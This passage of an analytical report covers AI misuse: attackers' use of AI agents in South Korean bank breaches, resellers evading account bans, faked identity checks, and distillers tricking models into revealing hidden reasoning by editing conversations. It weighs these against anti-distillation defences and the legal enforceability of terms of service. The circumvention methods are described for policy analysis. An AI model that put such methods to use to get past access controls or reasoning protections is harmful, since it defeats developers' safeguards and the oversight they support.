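Developers can pass on what their investigations find. Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters group and of the 2025 espionage campaign. It also referred some cases to the authorities, but there is little public evidence so far that these referrals have led to punishment, and Anthropic reports no arrests in the hacking, influence or weapons cases. That may reflect the countries involved, since Russia is unlikely to prosecute its own spies. Police inquiries can also take years.

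Published indicators are easier to assess. These are clues, such as web addresses, server locations and account names, that help other companies recognise the same group. In the French case, one shared identifier tied roughly 70 apparently independent sites to a single account, so a hosting company or social network could act against all of them. Anthropic's 2025 espionage report contained no indicators, so a company that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't use it to check its own network. The 2026 report lists indicators for many of its cases.

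Developers also receive information. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator because OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. The tip probably did more than a second ban by OpenAI alone would have, but the operator's return shows that the first ban hadn't persuaded them to stop.

### The cases nobody caught

All these reports leave out the misuse that developers missed. A company that describes ten operations may have caught ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand, and its report would look the same. A longer report also does not mean that misuse is growing, because the company may have hired more investigators or have more users to investigate.

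The cases probably over-represent careless people. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers to hide, but told Claude their institutions and jobs. Someone who never did that would have been harder to identify and less likely to appear in the report. Anthropic also says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

Developers have their own reasons for publishing, too. Threat reports make them look vigilant, and describing a model that did the work of a team of hackers also makes the model look very capable. The cases may still be true, but these incentives are a reason to give more weight to details that others can check, such as a live website or a broadcast, than to estimates like the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

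Developers usually can't see what happens to content or code after it leaves their services. For the Malaysian platform, the figures for views and likes came from the operators' own dashboards, and a firm that sells influence has a strong incentive to inflate them.

### The South Korean breaches

A hacker banned by one company may turn to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. A series of breaches in South Korea in autumn 2026 looks at first like evidence of this.

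The breaches at South Korean financial institutions came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, they were known to have affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). Eight days later, the Financial Services Commission put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, as Park reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). Regulators had also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, so the attacker didn't need exceptional skill.

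Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell from 675.5 trillion to 655.4 trillion won in 11 days, a drop of 3 per cent. Customers may have withdrawn money because the cyberattacks frightened them, though some of the drop may have been normal end-of-quarter movement.

The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls the breaches an early warning and links them to a DeepSeek model. It relies on public reports for this, so it doesn't independently confirm the link. The technical findings come from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike.

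*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source program from China that directs a language model to look for weaknesses in computer systems. Files in publicly accessible folders on the attacker's servers showed that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Claude Code.

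CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company pointed to a possible suspect in Guangdong but couldn't confirm the link. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that police were still examining whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

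The reported findings do not show that bans displaced this attacker, because they include no record of a lost account or of a later move to a model on the attacker's own machines. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a reseller. The model was therefore probably running on someone else's computers, and whoever ran it could have cut the attacker off. xAI can likewise withdraw access to Grok, which is a closed model.

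Even Claude's part is uncertain, because Claude Code can send requests to other companies' models, and GLM and Grok evidently powered some of the sessions. Coker writes that the attacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data, but Bot Mutiny notes that the report it relied on doesn't say which model powered the remaining sessions. If none of them used Claude, Anthropic had no model access to withdraw.

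The breaches show that an attacker can choose from several suppliers, and a reseller's refusal might not have mattered for long. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a determined attacker could rent computers and run a copy. The House committees say that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. According to an American developer they cite, that model can build complete tools for exploiting security flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

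A second campaign using ARTEX began on 17 October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes more than 200 targets, with extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. CrowdStrike's own report, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), mentions another commercial model, so this group didn't depend on DeepSeek alone either. Neither account cites confirmation from a government or a victim. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands.

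Better evidence of a move offline comes from North Korea. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that the South Korean security firm Genians found the state-backed group Kimsuky running language models on its own systems. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the blogger cyberwarrior76 says Genians recovered traces of three programs for doing this, and calls the move a rational response to two years of bans. The timing fits that explanation, but a spy agency might also want an offline model for secrecy. Genians says the group is still learning.

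Anthropic's cases suggest that many users combine Claude with other models. The Malian consultant used Claude to build a system that then ran on a local model, and the Chinese electronic warfare researcher connected the finished software to a model on an internal network. A platform for virologists in unsupported countries used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A ban can interrupt such work only while it still needs Claude.

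Closed models still seem to offer criminals something that free ones don't. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Other criminals steal and resell API keys, and Microsoft has gone to court over this kind of trade. Stolen keys also provide free computing and hide the user's identity, so the thefts alone don't prove that closed models are better. The attacks on the thirty companies are stronger evidence, because the group could have downloaded a free model without breaking in anywhere.

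## Do account bans and access barriers keep banned users out?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its Transparency Hub, compared with 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to an earlier edition. These totals cover every kind of violation and count accounts rather than people, so a rising total could mean that Anthropic is catching more violators or that it keeps banning the same ones. Banned users in China rarely have to find their own way back in, because there are businesses that sell them access.

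### The business of selling access

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade for the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in May 2026. Proxy resellers rely on suppliers, some of which acquire accounts in bulk while others provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards. The resellers turn these into a service that customers can pay for through WeChat or Alipay, and they also sell access wholesale to smaller sellers. Few participants handle more than one or two of these steps. When Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can be running within hours.

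Customers of a large reseller may not notice a ban. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a network of more than 20,000 accounts with no single point of failure. If 50 accounts were banned, the reseller could send their traffic through the rest. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese laboratories' systems automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one.

Most buyers probably aren't trying to copy a model. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists, individual developers and companies that build the access into their own products among the buyers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* draws on interviews with academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a US House committee report that says access was sold openly on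 Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where top listings showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. The committee also names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University as customers of proxy operators. That alone isn't evidence of distillation, since all five have many programmers who might just want help with code.

Ordinary customers still help distillers, because their payments keep the network running and their requests make distillation harder to spot. Anthropic found distillation traffic mixed with ordinary customers' requests in the 20,000-account network.

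Qian found that, despite the bans, resellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, which she puts at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they exploit free credits and discounts, split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, and sometimes use accounts bought with stolen cards.

Another part comes from cheating the customer. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and pass the request to a cheap one. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, whose work Qian cites, audited 17 such services and found that the practice was widespread. On a medical test, what resellers sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for Google's official API. A laboratory that bought access this way to train on a strong model's answers could receive a weaker model's answers instead.

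Resellers can also sell their users' conversations. Qian cites several Chinese developers who say resellers offer access mainly to collect conversations they can sell, though she could not verify how common this was. Anthropic later alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own reseller, which fits the same pattern. If the developers are right, a reseller can sell access below cost and still make money, so a modest rise in the cost of accounts might not raise its prices much.

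The Chinese authorities could do more about this than Anthropic can. Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but according to Qian most small resellers escape punishment, and the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. Prominent marketplaces can carry unauthorised listings too. Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, reports that eight OpenAI models and 18 Gemini models had disappeared from the international version of Baidu's Token Exchange marketplace by 30 November, after questions about how they got there. OpenAI and Google indicated they had not authorised the listings.

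### What a ban adds to the cost of an answer

For a reseller or a distiller, bans are a running cost. Suppose an account costs $20, yields 200 exchanges a day and has a 10 per cent chance of closure each day. (These numbers are invented.) It lasts ten days on average, because 1 ÷ 0.10 is 10, and so yields 2,000 exchanges. Spreading $20 over 2,000 exchanges adds one cent to each. In general:

cost per exchange = price of account × daily chance of closure ÷ exchanges per day

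| Daily chance of closure | Average life | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 4,000 | 0.5 cents |
| 10% | 10 days | 2,000 | 1 cent |
| 20% | 5 days | 1,000 | 2 cents |
| 50% | 2 days | 400 | 5 cents |

Doubling the closure rate from 10 to 20 per cent might take the developer a great deal of work, but it would add only a cent to the cost of each exchange. A million exchanges would cost $20,000 instead of $10,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, reaches the same conclusion without a calculation, calling the expected cost to distillers "trivial relative to the value of the extracted capabilities".

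Very fast bans have a larger effect. If a developer closes the account after two hours, as Anthropic says it has sometimes done, a distiller who spreads 200 exchanges evenly over a day completes only about 17, at about $1.20 each. The distiller would presumably respond by sending requests faster, so quick bans work best when new accounts also have low usage limits.

The model leaves out several factors that make bans more damaging. It assumes accounts are closed one at a time, but OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes action against whole networks. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of these coordinated accounts a week. A reseller that loses all its accounts at once has to stop work and may also lose customers.

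The model also uses a fixed price of $20 for each replacement. A network of 20,000 such accounts would need 2,000 new ones a day at the 10 per cent closure rate and 4,000 a day at 20 per cent, and suppliers might raise their prices or run out.

The model's other omissions make the developer's position look better than it is. An account opened with a stolen card costs the reseller almost nothing, and a reseller that sells the same conversations to three laboratories can spread its costs across the three sales. The model also leaves out the revenue that the developer loses through bans and the innocent customers it sometimes bans by mistake.

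### Proof of identity

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Phone numbers and payment cards are easy to buy in bulk, but this check should require a real person for each account, so the hypothetical network above would have to find 2,000 willing people a day.

In practice, the identity requirement is looser than that. Qian reports that AI-generated documents have passed identity checks on major platforms, and that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. The closest available price comparison is from Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project, where black-market scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If a verified identity added $30 to the $20 account, the cost per exchange would rise from 1 cent to 2.5 cents, which is still low. Anthropic also checks only some users, and Qian says she could still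 reach Claude from mainland China without triggering a check.

Honest customers have to send a passport or identity card to a foreign company, and anyone without a valid document may lose access. The people agents recruit could fare worse. Qian warns that criminals can reuse recruits' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, and police or creditors will look for the person in the photograph.

The co-founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information that their access to Claude Code stopped the week Anthropic announced the checks, though they didn't know whether the new rule was the reason. By the end of that weekend they had switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, although OpenAI also excludes customers in China.

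### Hidden reasoning

Developers have also tried to make a model's answers less useful to distillers who get access anyway, mainly by withholding the reasoning. Anthropic tested the effect by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Xu, a student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. That is a substantial difference, but the student trained on summaries still performed well. Xu gives no score for the student before training, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from distillation was lost by using summaries.

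OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that student models trained on exact reasoning again did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

Hiding a model's reasoning works only if users can't prompt the model to reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, first seen in July 2026, whose operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Anthropic had the same problem, and its main response is a change it calls "preserved thinking".

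Claude's API returns its reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers accessed the reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages that produced a block have changed. This rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

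On some models, a block is also unreadable to any account that isn't linked to the one that created it. This makes a ban by Anthropic more disruptive for distillers, who can no longer move their saved conversations to a new, unlinked account and continue extracting the reasoning there.

Early results look good for the developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic on a narrower measure, the number of "reasoning tokens extracted". A distiller that gets 99 per cent less reasoning may still collect as many ordinary answers as before. Anthropic also can't count extraction it hasn't detected.

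OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test in which AI attackers tried to extract reasoning from earlier prompts. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a very large improvement against known kinds of attack, but real distillers will look for new ones.

These measures burden honest customers in several ways. A coding agent that works for hours may shorten the start of its conversation to save money, or change its tools halfway through. With preserved thinking, a request with such a change fails unless the agent's developer adapts the software or agrees to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic offers its own method of shortening conversations and warns that dropping the reasoning can use significantly more tokens.

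Customers also pay for reasoning they can't read, since Anthropic bills Claude's thinking tokens as output even when it doesn't return the text. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone who can follow an agent's reasoning might stop it from deleting a customer database over a misread instruction, while someone who sees only a summary may find out afterwards. Researchers have also lost access to Gemini's reasoning, which some prominent early research relied on. Interconnects says Google probably stopped showing it for fear of distillation.

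### Answers that make poor training data

A developer could go further and alter its model's answers, as the American agencies recommend for suspected distillers. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defences of this general kind. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model answered 10,000 questions, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied each defence to the answers, trained a smaller student model on each altered set, and compared these students with one trained on the original answers.

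| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | no real effect | no real effect |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | little effect | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | no harm | little effect |

Paraphrasing gave almost no protection. Giving wrong answers to 30 per cent of the questions made the student slightly worse at conversation but did not affect its mathematics or programming. Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score, which was the only substantial protection among 27 combinations of defence and test. Jiang suggests that the student's programming held up because finished code already contains most of the reasoning. The student was also already a capable programmer, so it may have had little left to learn.

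Jiang assumed a naive distiller that asked each question once and trained on every answer it received. A real laboratory could check the answers first, and the US agencies say Chinese companies have systems for detecting such countermeasures. The teacher and student models also came from the same family, and the results might differ for unrelated models.

More sophisticated methods, such as the one in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, try to make a model's answers less useful for training a student model without making them less accurate. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, warn that it is easy to overrate these methods. They re-examined antidistillation sampling, one such method, and found that whether it counted as effective depended on the researchers' assumptions about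 how many queries an attacker could make, how much data it had and how it could use the API. A developer that tests only against a weak attacker could therefore overestimate how well its model is protected.

The harm to honest users depends on who gets the altered answers. If everyone gets them, Jiang's highest error rate would give every customer a wrong answer nearly a third of the time, which no business would accept. Restricting the errors to suspected distillers brings back the false-alarm problem. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes an older proposal that returns correct predictions for ordinary inputs and incorrect ones for unusual inputs. Under that proposal, a doctor asking about a very rare disease might get a wrong answer.

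Withholding reasoning has better evidence than altering answers. It also has the important practical advantage that the customer can see something is missing, whereas altered answers work only as long as nobody can tell they were changed.

### The move to Gemini 4

In early December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's newest models because Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences. According to Faisal's summary, Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon that resembled distillation. Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The Chinese companies' gains had so far been limited.

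The report names no Chinese company, and Google had not commented publicly. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) calls the story a rumour from a credible outlet, which seems about right.

If it is accurate, it is some evidence that the barriers work, because laboratories that could still get everything they wanted from Claude and GPT would have had less reason to go elsewhere. But it is also evidence of displacement, since the same companies are apparently pursuing the same aim with another supplier. Both can be true. Suppose a laboratory used to collect 10 million useful exchanges a month from Claude and now collects 1 million from Claude and 5 million from Gemini. Anthropic would see a fall of 90 per cent, while the laboratory's total would have fallen by 40 per cent. Nobody has published the total across all developers, so we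 don't know how much collection has fallen overall.

A third explanation is that the laboratories wanted Gemini 4 because it was new. Faisal gives its official release date as 2 December, one day before the report. MiniMax had also rushed to a new Claude model, without a crackdown to push it. Google was already a target, since the US agencies list several Gemini models among those that Chinese companies distilled in 2025. The release date also makes "limited" gains hard to interpret, because the laboratories had either obtained the models before the official release or barely started.

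The barriers probably worked for Anthropic and OpenAI. How much they restrain Chinese laboratories now depends on Google and on whichever company has the next model worth copying.

That gives each developer a financial reason to tolerate distillers, who are often paying customers. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, involving trillions of tokens, by refusing them. A rival that did nothing could collect some of that money. Anthropic warned in October that attackers would move to models with weaker protection, and said it was publishing its methods partly to persuade others to adopt them. The companies do cooperate to some extent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft.

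### Is delay enough?

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) draws on Qian's account of the market to argue that the United States can't win this contest. He says so many kinds of customer pay for access that the trade would survive even if no laboratory took part, and that the conversations laboratories want are "just a happy by-product". He expects the sellers to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. He thinks the US government's temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably would have worked, but they stopped distillation only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models. Uren sees more promise in action against particular companies, but doubts that Washington would risk its relations with Beijing for it.

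Uren's argument about access is persuasive. A Chinese programmer can evidently still get Claude, often for less than a legitimate customer in Nairobi pays. The barriers described here seem unlikely to change that soon, unless identity checks become universal and much harder to fake.

He is less persuasive about distillation, partly because he wrote in July, before the developers' autumn changes. If a model's reasoning never reaches customers in readable form, resellers can't save it in that form either, however many accounts they have. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the records they collect less valuable, even if the resale market stays open.

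The records still have value without the reasoning because they contain questions, answers and working code. Jiang's student learned programming well without it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, similarly distinguishes direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop, from purchases of other people's conversations, which are much harder to prevent.

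The developers can reply that they don't need to stop distillation completely. Xinzhiyuan reports that OpenAI aims to leave distillers with less data, higher costs and slower progress. This goal is more modest than the one Uren thinks impossible, and the evidence since July suggests that it is achievable. Nobody has measured how long the delay is. A student model that scores 72 per cent instead of 80 might be a few months behind, or it might catch up with a little more training of its own.

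Even a short delay is worth a lot to a company whose income depends on having the best model. It can also help defenders, who might use three extra months to repair software before a copied model makes its weaknesses easier to find. Delay helps much less against lasting dangers, because a delayed copy can still become an open-weight model.

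## Would a court enforce the terms?

Bans and technical barriers can stop a distiller from collecting more answers, but only a court could make it pay for the answers it already has or stop it from selling a model trained on them. As of early December 2026, no major AI developer appears to have sued anyone for distilling its models. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had violated its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), but it doesn't seem to have sued any of them.

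No judge seems to have ruled on a clause against distillation, so lawyers reason from cases about phone listings, song lyrics and insurance quotes. Under US law, those cases suggest that a developer has a reasonable but uncertain contract claim against a laboratory that opened its own accounts, and a very weak one against a laboratory that got the model's answers from somebody else. The developer's position improves if the laboratory used stolen credentials or tricked the model into outputting information that customers aren't supposed to see.

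### Who owns a model's answer?

Copyright would be the most useful claim because it binds even people who never accepted any terms. The developer would have to show that it owns a copyright and that the distiller copied protected material. Henderson and Lemley argue that the developer would probably be unable to show that it owns a copyright in the model's answers, parameters or training data.

US copyright protects only work with a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and it won't register text that a machine wrote from a prompt alone. A customer who adds enough creative work may own a copyright in the result, but the developer doesn't. OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in an answer to the customer. *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that OpenAI would find it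 hard to argue infringement. Anthropic assigns its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, but this condition gains it nothing because it has no copyright in the answers.

The model's parameters are probably no better protected. Software sets them during training, and no person chooses them individually. They are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover a method of operation. The training data mostly belongs to other people. A developer could argue that its model stores a protected collection of that data, but this argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but a distiller doesn't copy that software.

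An ordinary software licence works because copying the software without permission is illegal, so the owner can withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the conditions. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, nobody needs permission to copy them, and there may be nothing to license. A lack of copyright also weakens claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which penalises people who break digital locks on copyrighted works. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but the Act doesn't protect that encryption if the reasoning has no copyright.

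The law on model parameters is unsettled, so Henderson and Lemley's view of them is a prediction. Their view of the model's answers, which are what a distiller takes, has firmer support.

### Did the distiller agree?

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on the customer's promise. California law governs most of Anthropic's business contracts outside Europe. To win a breach of contract claim under that law, a developer has to prove that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the customer broke a term, and that the breach caused it a loss.

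Proving that a customer agreed to the terms is usually easy. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, enforces terms that users had to click to accept, but not terms that are only posted on the site. A notice beside a sign-up button falls in between. When they checked, Claude required users to accept its terms to open an account, while ChatGPT displayed a notice with a link.

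A free chatbot that needs no account is harder to protect through terms of service. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge found that Meta's terms didn't prohibit a company from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory in Hangzhou opens 200 accounts with an AI developer under invented names and clicks "I agree" each time. The agreements still bind the engineer despite the false names. If the engineer was acting for the laboratory, the laboratory is probably bound too, though the developer would have to prove who was behind the accounts.

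If the same laboratory buys saved conversations from a proxy reseller, it has not promised the developer anything. The developer could sue the reseller, which may have little money, or accuse the laboratory of inducing the reseller to break its contract. For the second claim, the developer would need evidence that the laboratory knew about the contract, and copyright law may also block the claim. Courts have dismissed some similar claims in other generative AI cases.

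Henderson and Lemley doubted that the first customer would be in breach, since AI companies generally let customers share answers. OpenAI's November 2026 policy partly closes that gap by forbidding customers to pass on answers for training a substitute model, but it binds only the customer.

### What did the developer lose?

A distiller with a valid account has paid for every answer. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends $500,000 on access, trains a model partly on the answers, and sells $20 million of services. The developer can't simply claim the $20 million, because it would have to show how many of those customers it would otherwise have had and how much of the model's appeal came from the distilled answers rather than the laboratory's own work.

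Outsiders have not been able to work this out for any Chinese model. A lawsuit might help, because a US court can order a defendant to hand over its training records, which would be better evidence than any detector can provide. A developer might also find it easier to get an injunction against further use than damages, since judges are more willing to grant one when damages would be hard to calculate.

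*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) raised a more basic problem. X, the social network, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts. The judge found no injury from the copying, partly because X had only a licence to the posts and didn't own them. Henderson and Lemley think a developer that disclaims ownership of its model's answers would face the same objection.

The developer's loss is much easier to prove when the distiller didn't pay. If the distiller used a stolen card or another customer's API key, the developer can cite the price of the service.

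### Can copyright law cancel the promise?

Even a clear promise and a proven loss may not be enough, because of preemption, the rule under which federal copyright law displaces some claims made under state law. Contract law is state law. A court can apply preemption in two ways:

- Express preemption comes from the Copyright Act itself, which displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.
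- Conflict preemption applies when enforcing the state-law claim would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

Judges have disagreed sharply about contracts:

| Case | What the defendant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (Seventh Circuit, 1996) | Bought a database of phone listings and used it commercially, against its licence | Contract enforced |
| *Bowers v. Baystate* (Federal Circuit, 2003) | Reverse-engineered a rival's software, against its licence | Contract enforced |
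| *ML Genius v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2022) | Allegedly copied song lyrics from a website that forbade it | Claim displaced |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (California trial court, 2024) | Collected and sold public posts, against the site's terms | Claims displaced |

*ProCD* is the developers' best precedent. Phone listings, like a model's answers, have no copyright, but the court enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright, because a contract restricts only its parties while copyright restricts everyone. *Bowers* is also useful because the defendant was a competitor that had studied the product to build its own.

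Henderson and Lemley say that many courts follow *ProCD*, but that the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits don't. The uncertainty about the Ninth Circuit is a problem for developers, because a case under California law could easily end up there.

*Genius* is the distillers' best precedent. Genius ran a website of song lyrics but didn't own the rights to them. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions and tried to enforce the website's terms. The Second Circuit ruled that Genius was using a contract to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. This applies even when the claimant has no copyright, because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a contract restricting their use would defeat that purpose.

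Henderson and Lemley see distillation as almost exactly like *Genius*. The developer's best reply is that its clause restricts a use, whereas Genius objected to copying. A customer may copy Claude's answers, print them and sell them in a book, but may not train certain models on them. That restriction could count as the extra element, especially in a court that already favours *ProCD*. The distiller would answer that nobody can train a model on text without copying it first.

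The ruling in *X Corp.* would be harder for the developer to overcome, because the judge, William Alsup, looked at what the terms did in practice. He objected that "a massive regime of adhesive terms", or take-it-or-leave-it contracts with hundreds of millions of people, would give X a private version of copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models has every fault he identified, because it gives the developer control over material that Congress left free, takes back rights that customers were told they had, and stops customers from relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

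But Alsup was a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow his ruling. He also distinguished the case from one in which two sophisticated businesses had negotiated a contract. A developer might therefore do better against a large customer that signed an agreement than against someone who clicked to accept the terms.

Two legal technology companies are in a dispute over such a contract. Fastcase licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, then sued in November 2025. According to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*, Fastcase says the licence allowed only internal research, and that Alexi used the data to become a direct competitor. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports Alexi's answer that the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its AI product. The dispute is largely about what the two companies agreed,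 a much more ordinary question for a court than whether millions of users have signed away a freedom.

Developers also have to defend the ban against competition law. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are more suspicious when a company agrees to deal on condition that the customer won't compete. They overstate the danger for developers when they add that California voids agreements not to compete. The California Supreme Court decided in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses aren't automatically void, and that a court has to weigh their effect on competition. A ban on training any rival model, with no time limit, might still fail that test if the developer had a large share of the market.

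### Rules against misuse

Courts are more likely to enforce terms that forbid hacking, deception or surveillance. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the organisers of a disinformation campaign who had used ChatGPT to write replies on social media. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not to copying. Many courts would probably accept that this differs from a copyright claim, though Alsup's approach could threaten even these terms.

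The people who were deceived have no contract with OpenAI, so they depend on the company's willingness to sue. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their bans on competition long before their rules against harming other people.

Open-weight licences are even harder to enforce. If copyright doesn't protect the parameters, Meta can't claim infringement when someone breaks the Llama licence, and its rules bind only those who agreed to them. People often upload copies without the original terms. When Llama's parameters first leaked, Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted them, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to dispute the notices.

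Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI are unlawful. A statute binds people who never accepted any terms, and voters have some influence over it, whereas a company writes its terms to suit itself. Henderson and Lemley also worry that terms a court might not enforce may still lead a careful researcher to drop a project, while someone running a fraud will ignore them. AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms by distilling a model.

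One reply is that companies can forbid things that a US legislature can't. The US Constitution protects a good deal of hate speech and disinformation, and Henderson and Lemley accept that contracts could help restrict them. Terms can also influence a large company that would rather comply than spend years in court, even if it expected to win. These are good reasons to keep rules against misuse in contracts, but they are weaker reasons for a ban on competing models, which mainly protects the developer.

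### Does distillation steal a trade secret?

A developer could bring a trade secret claim against people who aren't bound by its contract. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer has to show that its information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect the information, and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it. Someone who obtained the secret indirectly can also be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had been taken improperly. A laboratory that bought conversations from a reseller could therefore be a defendant.

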